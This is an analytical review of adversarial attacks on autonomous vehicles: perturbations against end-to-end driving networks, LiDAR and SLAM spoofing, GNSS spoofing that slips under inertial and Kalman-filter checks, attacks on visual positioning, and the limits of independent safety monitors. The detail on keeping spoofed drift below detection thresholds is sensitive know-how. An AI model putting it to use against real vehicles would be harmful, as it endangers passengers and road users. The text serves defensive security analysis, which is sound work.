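Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make changes that are hard for people to notice. They attacked SimLingo on ten routes, altering one camera frame in ten. SimLingo completed every route without the attack. Under attack, it completed 17% of the distance on average, was off the road for about 40% of it by the paper's measure, and had 1.5 collisions per route.

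They compared this with older attacks, and the results suggest that tests on recorded images are a poor guide to what happens on the road. On recorded images, where the output doesn't move the vehicle, a standard attack called PGD succeeded 95% of the time in daylight, while one that shifts colours succeeded only 32% of the time. In closed-loop driving, the order reversed. SimLingo still completed 23% of the distance under PGD but never got going under the colour attack.

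This was a purely digital adversarial example. The attacker has to change the image after the camera has recorded it and needs detailed access to part of the network. Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to make, and a car at 50 km/h travels 93 m in that time. Zeng and colleagues suggest printing the patterns, but that would be a different attack.

They also conclude that any agent built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is highly susceptible, but their transfer results don't support that. Attacks designed on SimLingo succeeded against Transfuser only 13% of the time, although attacks designed on Transfuser succeeded against SimLingo 47% of the time.

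None of the four studies gave an end-to-end agent a coherent false scene. This wouldn't be especially hard in a simulator, which could add the same nonexistent car to both the camera and LiDAR data, or to just one. Running a modular stack with the same sensors through the same test would address the exposure argument directly. Until somebody does that, the comparison has to rely on a worked example.

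### A false stopped car in two architectures

Suppose a vehicle with a camera and a LiDAR travels at 50 km/h on an empty road. A spoofer adds a convincing stationary car 20 m ahead to the LiDAR data. The camera still shows an empty road.

In a modular stack with late fusion, the LiDAR detector reports a car and the camera detector reports nothing, so the software has an explicit conflict. The conflict alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because a camera might also miss a real car in bad light. But the software can look for more evidence, such as whether the car jumps between frames or whether radar also detects it. At ten frames a second, it will receive about four more LiDAR frames before the vehicle has to brake hard.

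If a detection from one sensor is enough to trigger the brakes, a false detection of a car stops the vehicle unnecessarily. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents this, but the vehicle would then also keep driving toward a real car that only one sensor detected.

A pure end-to-end model feeds the camera and LiDAR readings into one network, which outputs a path. It has no hand-written rule for resolving a conflict between them, so the outcome depends on what the network learned. The car may brake because dense LiDAR points ahead nearly always coincided with braking in the training data, or continue because the network relies mostly on the camera.

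A compromise between braking fully and not braking may be worse than either. Suppose the network would brake at 7 m/s² if both sensors reported a car, not at all if neither did, and at 60% of the full rate, or 4.2 m/s², if they conflicted. At 4.2 m/s², the vehicle needs 23 m to stop. If the car is false, the vehicle stops fairly violently for no reason. If the car is real and the camera missed it, the vehicle hits it at 18 km/h.

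Not every model averages in this way. Alpamayo's path generator samples from many possible paths, and by default it draws only one, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). Drawing ten paths might reveal the conflict, for example if six braked and four drove on, but a single path would not show it.

Adding an occupancy output helps less than it seems to. If the network has already merged the sensor data, the output might show an occupied space 20 m ahead but not that only the LiDAR detected something there. A written explanation such as "braking for a stopped car" has the same limitation.

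An end-to-end model could restore the explicit conflict between sensors by having a separate output for each one, while a modular stack that merges raw camera and LiDAR data before detection loses it. The useful distinction is therefore whether a design keeps each sensor's evidence separate long enough to compare it.

If the spoofer also made the car appear in the camera image, neither architecture could detect a conflict between the sensors. Both should brake, because their inputs would look like those from a real car. For the same reason, training a network to resist small changes in its input doesn't help against a coherent spoof.

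### Driving with cameras alone

A vehicle that drives using only cameras has no LiDAR to spoof, so the false car in the last example couldn't arise. Discussions of sensor redundancy tend to skip this advantage. However, the vehicle also has no sensor that measures distance directly, and the only checks left are motion, parallax and prior knowledge.

Motion can resolve some illusions. As the vehicle approaches, a half-size picture of a car 10 m ahead grows faster than a real car 20 m ahead. For a stationary object of width *s* in the image, the distance is

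*Z* = *vs*/*ṡ*,

where *v* is the vehicle's speed and *ṡ* is how fast the width grows. The wheel sensors supply *v*, so the check doesn't depend entirely on the camera.

It does depend on the object standing still. The table shows what a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would record from a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h:

| Object ahead | Width now | Width after 0.1 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
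| Real car, parked 20 m ahead | 90 pixels | 96.7 pixels |
| Half-size picture, fixed 10 m ahead | 90 pixels | 104.5 pixels |
| Half-size picture on a vehicle 10 m ahead, moving at 25 km/h | 90 pixels | 96.7 pixels |

The picture on the moving vehicle is half as far away as the real parked car would be and approaches at half the speed, so it grows exactly as the car would. The network can't distinguish the two by size and growth alone, but it could if it also uses the road visible beneath the picture or the edges of the vehicle carrying it.

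Parallax between two cameras is a better check, because the shift between their images depends on an object's distance, not its motion. The cameras' views must overlap, and the system must correctly match points between the images, which repeating stripes can prevent.

Prior knowledge helps mainly against absurd scenes, and a stopped car is an ordinary thing to find on a road.

More cameras of the same kind add little protection against adversarial examples. If the same network processes every image, a pattern that fools it in one view may well fool it in the next. If the network misses a solid object, a car with only cameras has no lidar or radar to detect it. The older Tesla, for example, failed to detect a wall painted as a road. The newer one stopped, which shows that cameras can be enough.

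Spoofing several cameras coherently would be very hard, because the attacker would have to supply matching false images from every viewpoint. The interference that Sahu and colleagues simulated produced only blur and coloured strips. Illusions and patterns on real objects are a more realistic threat to a camera-only car.

For now, an attentive driver provides another check in many such cars, though driverless cars lack it. Tesla warns that its self-driving features don't guarantee collision avoidance and tells drivers to watch the road at all times. Drivers see the road directly and judge it for themselves, so interference with the cameras wouldn't mislead them.

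### Independent monitors and the errors they share

Developers can replace some of that independence by adding a second channel that checks the first. Waymo, for example, uses an onboard layer to check the paths its model proposes, and describes that layer as AI-based and as a "hard backstop" if a path risks a collision.

How much such a layer helps depends on where it gets its information about the road. Waymo lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same model that proposes the paths. If the layer relies only on that model to detect pedestrians and the model misses one, the layer will approve a path through the pedestrian. Waymo doesn't say how much the layer relies on these signals, so it's unclear whether its system has this weakness.

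Nvidia pairs Alpamayo with a separate perception and planning stack. If both use the same LiDAR, both receive any false points in its data, although the pairing looks more independent because each has its own way of turning readings into a path.

Even a small overlap between the main model's misses and the monitor's can greatly increase the number of obstacles that both miss. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss one obstacle in a million. If 10% of each one's misses have a common cause, such as a dirty lens or a gap in shared training data, both will miss about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. That estimate is optimistic under attack, because an attacker will look for the common cause.

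A separate collision check is most useful against adversarial examples that hide solid objects. It can be very simple, because it only has to test whether any LiDAR or radar returns lie in the space the vehicle is about to enter. An adversarial pattern that makes a network miss a parked van leaves those returns in place, and the check can detect them without recognising the van. It doesn't help with a missed stop sign, because the sign isn't in the vehicle's path.

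The same check can make matters worse when the attack adds a false car. It can mistake points that a laser injects into the LiDAR data for an obstacle and brake. Autoware stopped for a false wall in this way. If either channel can stop the vehicle, accidental stops also add up. Two channels that each brake for nothing once in 10,000 km will together do so about twice in that distance.

Flooding the LiDAR causes the opposite problem, so a collision check has to treat missing returns as unknown space. Basing the check on a different sensor from the one the main model depends on most would help with both problems. For a model that relies mainly on LiDAR, the check could use radar, though radar gives coarser outlines.

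Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's built-in safety controller for its smaller losses under attack, which is plausible, though the two agents also differ in other ways. They also blame the controller for the needless stops that kept Interfuser from finishing the route when it wasn't under attack.

Most monitors are weakest against false stops. In the tests by Wong and colleagues, rules and controllers overrode false steering, but nothing overrode a false stop. A path that ends in a standstill usually stays within physical limits and hits nothing, so a layer that checks for dangerous paths is unlikely to reject it. To reject a needless stop, a monitor would have to establish with high confidence that the road is clear, and an error would send the car into whatever is there.

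## Learned navigation and positioning under both threats

A false car on the road may jump or vanish within a few frames, which the software can use to reject it. A false position is harder to reject because a vehicle could be almost anywhere on the road network. If a GNSS receiver reports a position 40 m down the street from the vehicle, the software can detect the error only by comparing that position with earlier ones or with the surroundings.

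Position errors also persist, because software that tracks position adds each movement to its previous estimate, while an object detector mostly starts again with each frame. After a single 1° error in heading, the calculated path moves another 1.7 m away from the true one with every 100 m driven, even if the software makes no further mistakes. The vehicle needs an outside reference, such as GNSS or a map, to remove these errors, so an attacker who falsifies the reference also disables the correction.

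### What a false position does to the vehicle

The damage from a false position depends on what the vehicle uses the position for. Route guidance, which picks streets and turns, tolerates errors of several metres. A larger error can cause a wrong turn, but the vehicle still follows the lane and avoids obstacles that its other sensors detect. Xu and colleagues describe how an attacker could lead a vehicle to the wrong destination by shifting its GPS position slightly and continuously. In other uses, a false position can have an immediate effect, such as a drone landing at once because its false position is in a no-fly zone.

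Lane-level positioning, which places the vehicle within its lane on a detailed map, tolerates much less error. If the estimate is half a metre too far left, the car steers half a metre right of centre while its estimated position is centred. *D-SLAMSpoof* cites an earlier analysis in which an error of 0.29 m on an ordinary road, or 0.74 m on a motorway, could take the car out of its lane. Self-driving cars rely heavily on sensor fusion because they need this precision, according to the 2025 survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues.

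Some learned navigation systems work without a map. A network chooses a path using camera images and the direction to a goal. A false position mainly corrupts that direction. If the goal is 200 m straight ahead and the false position is 50 m to the right of the true one, the goal appears 14° to the left. The vehicle should still avoid walls and people, but it will end up 50 m from its goal. This is a prediction from how such systems work, because published tests of this case are hard to find.

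End-to-end driving models can use position for both routing and steering. In the driving agent TCP, a GPS rule can overrule the network's path, so a false position that would otherwise change only the route can affect the steering.

### How much drift an inertial check must tolerate

An IMU doesn't depend on outside signals, so it seems an ideal check on GNSS. Its weakness is bias, a small constant error in the measured acceleration. Software adds up acceleration twice to get distance, so an uncorrected bias *b* produces a position error after time *t* of

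½*bt*².

A bias of 0.05 m/s² in measured acceleration causes a position error of 2.5 m after 10 seconds and 90 m after a minute. Even with a good accelerometer, this can happen if the software misjudges the vehicle's tilt by 0.3°, because it then mistakes about 0.05 m/s² of gravity for forward acceleration.

A check that compares GNSS with the IMU over 10 seconds must therefore tolerate a difference of at least 2.5 m to avoid false alarms. A spoofer who shifts the position by 2 m in that time stays within the limit. Restarting the comparison from the latest GNSS position every 10 seconds keeps the tolerance small, but the attacker can then add up to 2.5 m in each interval, or 15 m a minute.

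A better threshold can't always distinguish spoofing from accelerometer bias. Suppose a spoofer makes the GNSS position drift by ½*at*², with *a* = 0.04 m/s². Genuine GNSS signals and an accelerometer with a bias of 0.04 m/s² would produce the same disagreement. Software that uses GNSS to estimate the accelerometer's bias will then wrongly adjust an accurate accelerometer's readings, and after a minute the calculated position will be 72 m off.

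By then, the calculated speed is also wrong by 2.4 m/s, or nearly 9 km/h, which a wheel sensor would easily reveal. The table shows how other measurements narrow the gap for a car travelling at 50 km/h, using illustrative errors for each sensor. The noise in the GNSS position, often a metre or more, is additional.

| GNSS compared with | Tolerance after 10 s | Tolerance after 60 s | Direction covered |
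|---|---:|---:|---|
| Accelerometer with a bias of 0.05 m/s² | 2.5 m | 90 m | Any |
| Wheel speed with a 1% error | 1.4 m | 8.3 m | Along the road |
| Camera view of lane markings, accurate to 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | Across the road |
| LiDAR matched to a map, accurate to 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | Both, if the surroundings are distinctive |

The wheel sensor helps because the software adds up its speed readings only once to get position, so the error grows in proportion to time rather than time squared. Lane markings and maps help more because their errors don't build up.

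Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, use camera-based lane detection to detect and correct the sideways deviations that GPS spoofing causes. A sudden shift of exactly one lane might still match the markings, since one lane looks much like the next. But the IMU would detect a sudden 3.5 m jump, and a slow drift has to pass through positions that don't match the markings, so an attacker would have to get past both checks.

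### When fusion discards the correct sensor

Many self-driving systems combine GNSS with an IMU and LiDAR scans matched to a map. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) questioned the assumption that a false GNSS position should have little effect when an accurate LiDAR position is available. Later work explains how the fusion can fail.

The fusion software typically uses a Kalman filter, which corrects its predicted position, *x*, with each measurement, *y*:

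new estimate = *x* + *K*(*y* − *x*).

The gain, *K*, sets how much weight the measurement gets. Filters usually also ignore any measurement too far from the prediction, because it is normally a fault. If that limit is 1 m and false GNSS signals gradually pull the estimate 1.2 m to the left, the LiDAR's correct position is now 1.2 m from the prediction, so the filter rejects it as an outlier. From then on, only the false signals update the estimate.

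According to Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), earlier studies attributed this takeover mainly to sensor noise and how often each sensor reports. Their own analysis found that the vehicle's motion matters too. As a simulated vehicle accelerated, the filter gave GNSS more weight, and the same false offset pushed the estimate further off. They compared attacks timed to acceleration or steady cruising with the earlier method, which started at random points. Both used recorded drives and simulated GPS signals:

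| | Timed to the vehicle's motion | Earlier method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks that would take the car off the road | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Average time needed | 16.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Attacks that would put it in the oncoming lane | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| Average time needed | 21.8 s | 24.5 s |

A vehicle had to deviate sideways by 0.895 m to leave the road and by 2.405 m to reach the oncoming lane. An accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² could by itself cause a position error of 6.9 m after 16.6 seconds, so an inertial check alone might not detect either deviation. The false GPS offset may be larger than the deviation it causes, which would make the offset easier to detect.

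The team also tested a real vehicle running Apollo, and it hit the kerb. The vehicle drove at only 1 to 4 m/s, and for legal reasons the team did not transmit the false positions by radio. The test confirms that the software steers a vehicle off course when it receives these positions, but it doesn't show how often a roadside transmitter could produce them or what would happen at 50 km/h. An attacker would also have to track the car's speed and heading and keep the signal quality looking normal.

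*The Ghost Navigator* suggests comparing the LiDAR and GPS positions directly, and says that monitoring the filter's internal state is unlikely to catch small changes that build up slowly. The filter already makes a similar comparison whenever it rejects a LiDAR position, so a simple improvement would be to treat a long run of rejections as a warning. Lane markings could then help show which sensor is wrong.

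### False walls and LiDAR positioning

A LiDAR used to check GNSS can itself receive false signals. Many robots and some cars use SLAM, short for simultaneous localization and mapping, which builds a map while tracking the vehicle's position in it. To measure movement, LiDAR-based SLAM looks for the rotation *R* and shift *s* that best line up a new scan with earlier ones, for example by minimising the sum of

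|*Rp*ᵢ + *s* − *q*ᵢ|²

over all points, where *p*ᵢ is a point in the new scan and *q*ᵢ is the nearest point in the old one. This procedure doesn't require a neural network.

False points can bias the fit. If 1,000 real points indicate no movement and 500 false ones indicate a movement of 0.3 m, the best fit is a movement of 0.1 m. At ten frames a second, that would be a drift of 1 m/s. SLAM software resists this by ignoring points that match badly, and a street with many corners and poles provides plenty of good matches.

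*SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of at least 4.2 m, more than the width of a typical lane. Its successor, *D-SLAMSpoof*, published by Nagata and colleagues in March 2026, reports that such attacks had mostly been limited to places with few distinctive features. The new attack uses moving false structures and also works in feature-rich places.

In simulation, the team placed a spoofer at 100 points along each of three routes from an open campus dataset. Averaged over three SLAM programs, the attack caused an error of 3 m or more in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. In a real indoor test with a VLP-16, the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs. The indoor result slightly overstates the evidence, because the 100 runs per recording were repeated calculations with different random starting values, not separate attacks, and because the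 VLP-16 is unusually easy to spoof.

No ordinary street has a wall that keeps moving towards the vehicle and away again, so this spoof is partial rather than coherent. Better matching software could in principle reject it, but LiDARs with random pulse timing, which the team recommends, should help more.

The ISD-SLAM defence compares SLAM's estimates of direction and speed with those from the IMU and wheel sensors, which a laser attack can't affect. It combines the two differences into one score. If the score is too high, the software discards the SLAM position and continues with the IMU and wheel sensors alone. After the attack, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

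Two of the SLAM programs that failed already mixed data from an IMU into their estimates. Keeping the inertial data separate instead made the attack detectable. In simulated attacks on two test routes, 96% of the alarms from ISD-SLAM's detector were correct (a precision of 0.96), and it caught 97% of the errors (a recall of 0.97). The paper shows the reduction in drift only as a graph, in which the position error no longer grows sharply, so it gives no number to compare with the width of a lane.

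The precision would be lower in everyday driving, where attacks are rare. The team tuned the detector on simulated drives and acknowledges that its settings are hard to choose for an unknown route. The detector looks for abrupt errors, so it could miss a drift slow enough to pass for sensor error.

Even after a correct alarm, a car that switches to motion sensors can rely on them only briefly. With an accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s², the position error reaches 0.29 m after 3.4 seconds and 0.74 m after 5.4 seconds. Wheel sensors keep the position along the road accurate for longer, but the sideways position still depends on the heading. The car should therefore slow down or follow the lane markings instead of waiting for the attack to end.

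### Accurate images that match the wrong place

Cameras can also provide a position. Visual odometry estimates how far and in which direction a camera has moved between two images. Place recognition finds the stored image most similar to the current one and uses its location. Neural networks do both tasks well, but adversarial examples can cause errors in either without the attacker falsifying any sensor reading.

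Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, put a pattern the size of a large billboard on a simulated building and flew a virtual drone past it. After 10 m, the network's position error was 80% of the distance travelled. The network wasn't very accurate even without the pattern, with an error of about 26%. On flights that the team hadn't used to design the pattern, the error was 61%. Random patterns didn't increase the error.

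The effect was smaller in images from a real indoor drone, where the error after 1.56 m rose from about 15% to 22%. When the network's estimates steered the virtual drone for 45 m, the pattern raised the error only from about 63% to 71%. The network is old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show how one object in view can corrupt many consecutive movement estimates, causing errors to accumulate.

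Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, tested attacks on place recognition by making small digital changes to 3,876 street images. They designed the changes on one network and tested them on that network and three others. The share of images matched to within 3 m of the right place fell from 86.2% to 24.5% on the first network, but only from 84.8% to 67.9% on the most accurate of the others. As with traffic signs, the attacks transferred poorly to networks they weren't designed on.

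Many of the wrong matches were far from the car's true position. The average error on the first network rose from 3 m to 354 m, while the median rose from 1 m to 8 m. A car can't move hundreds of metres between two images, so checking matches against the car's speed would remove the worst of these errors. A GNSS spoofer who shifts the reported position gradually is harder to detect this way.

Malone and colleagues also simulated a robot that changes its speed when it detects attacks. A detector that caught 75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 25% of ordinary images roughly halved the average error. They assumed those rates rather than building the detector, so the result is a target for engineers. The largest errors remained, at nearly 35 m indoors with one network.

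*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (Gkeka, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that digital noise made camera-based SLAM lose track of its position in about 76% of the frames of one recording. In another recording, made around a desk with many objects in view, it never lost track, even with the strongest noise. The software can detect when it has lost track and slow the vehicle down, but a confident wrong match gives no such warning.

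Map-free navigation is also vulnerable to adversarial patterns. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) tested these patterns on objects that a robot had to find. In one test, a network failed to detect a patterned television from 89% of viewpoints. In another, the robot's success rate fell by an average of 22% across all the targets. Although the two figures come from different tests, they fit the evidence from driving that fooling a detector is easier than making the whole vehicle fail.

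Moving patterns are a borderline case. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori simulated a patch whose content moves steadily in one direction, and it caused serious errors in visual odometry that tracks image features without a neural network. Train passengers experience a similar effect when a neighbouring train departs and their own seems to move. The camera records the patch accurately, and a moving camera would record similar motion in that part of the image, so this is closer to a physical illusion than to an error of a learned function. An IMU that measures no acceleration would help expose the illusion.

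### Which defences carry over

Checks of the estimated position against wheel sensors and the IMU transfer best between the two threats, because they test the vehicle's motion and don't depend on why the position is wrong. They can catch a replayed satellite signal, a false LiDAR wall or a mismatched photograph, provided the estimated position shifts faster than the sensors' own errors could explain.

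Other defences protect only one source, such as message authentication for GNSS or adversarial training for an image-matching network. Combining GNSS with visual positioning still helps, because an attacker who wants a consistent false position must then spoof the receiver and also find a pattern that makes visual positioning give the same false position. None of the attacks on visual positioning described here did both.

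A second GNSS receiver a few metres away exposes a simple spoofer, but it may protect less than it once seemed to. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) spoofed two receivers while preserving the distance between them, with an average error of 0.97 m. Receivers accurate only to a metre or so could easily miss that error, but receivers that measure their spacing to within centimetres should still detect it.

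Vehicles can also limit the harm from a false position if they follow the lane their cameras detect and use absolute position only to plan the route. A 2 m position error then has little effect. Relying on cameras to steer makes them more vulnerable to patterns that fool the cameras, so they still need a separate check for obstacles and road edges.

### Spoofing outside the laboratory

GNSS spoofing already affects ships and aircraft. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) summarises a September 2026 Georgia Tech study of the positions broadcast by more than 367,000 ships. The study identified 31 areas with persistent GPS abnormalities and found strong evidence of large-area spoofing in at least 22 of them. It detected activity in the Red Sea months before the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. RNTF says people have attributed that accident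 to spoofing. RNTF campaigns for alternatives to GPS, so it has an interest in the subject, but the ship data come from the university.

Some of the affected ships appeared to make physically impossible movements. Such spoofing produces positions that are inconsistent over time, and comparing them with the ship's speed would expose it. The study probably missed more careful attacks, because it searched for abnormal positions and a slow, plausible drift wouldn't look abnormal.

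*Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2026, lists the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and the Baltic region as hotspots where attacks are increasing. The US aviation authority can't detect spoofing as it happens and investigates only after somebody reports it. A 2022 incident near Dallas delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots switched to ground-based navigation and radar guidance, which didn't depend on satellites.

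It isn't always clear which kind of attack occurred, because "interference" can mean jamming, spoofing or an accident. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes interference on 29 January 2026 that involved seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach.

The cases at sea and in the air show that people transmit false satellite signals on a large scale, but they don't show how a learned driving system would respond. Comparable public reports about self-driving cars or civilian drones in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. A self-driving car that entered a spoofed area would receive the false signals even if nobody meant to attack it. Because large-area spoofing doesn't follow any one vehicle's movements, a basic check against the car's wheel speed might be enough to reject them.
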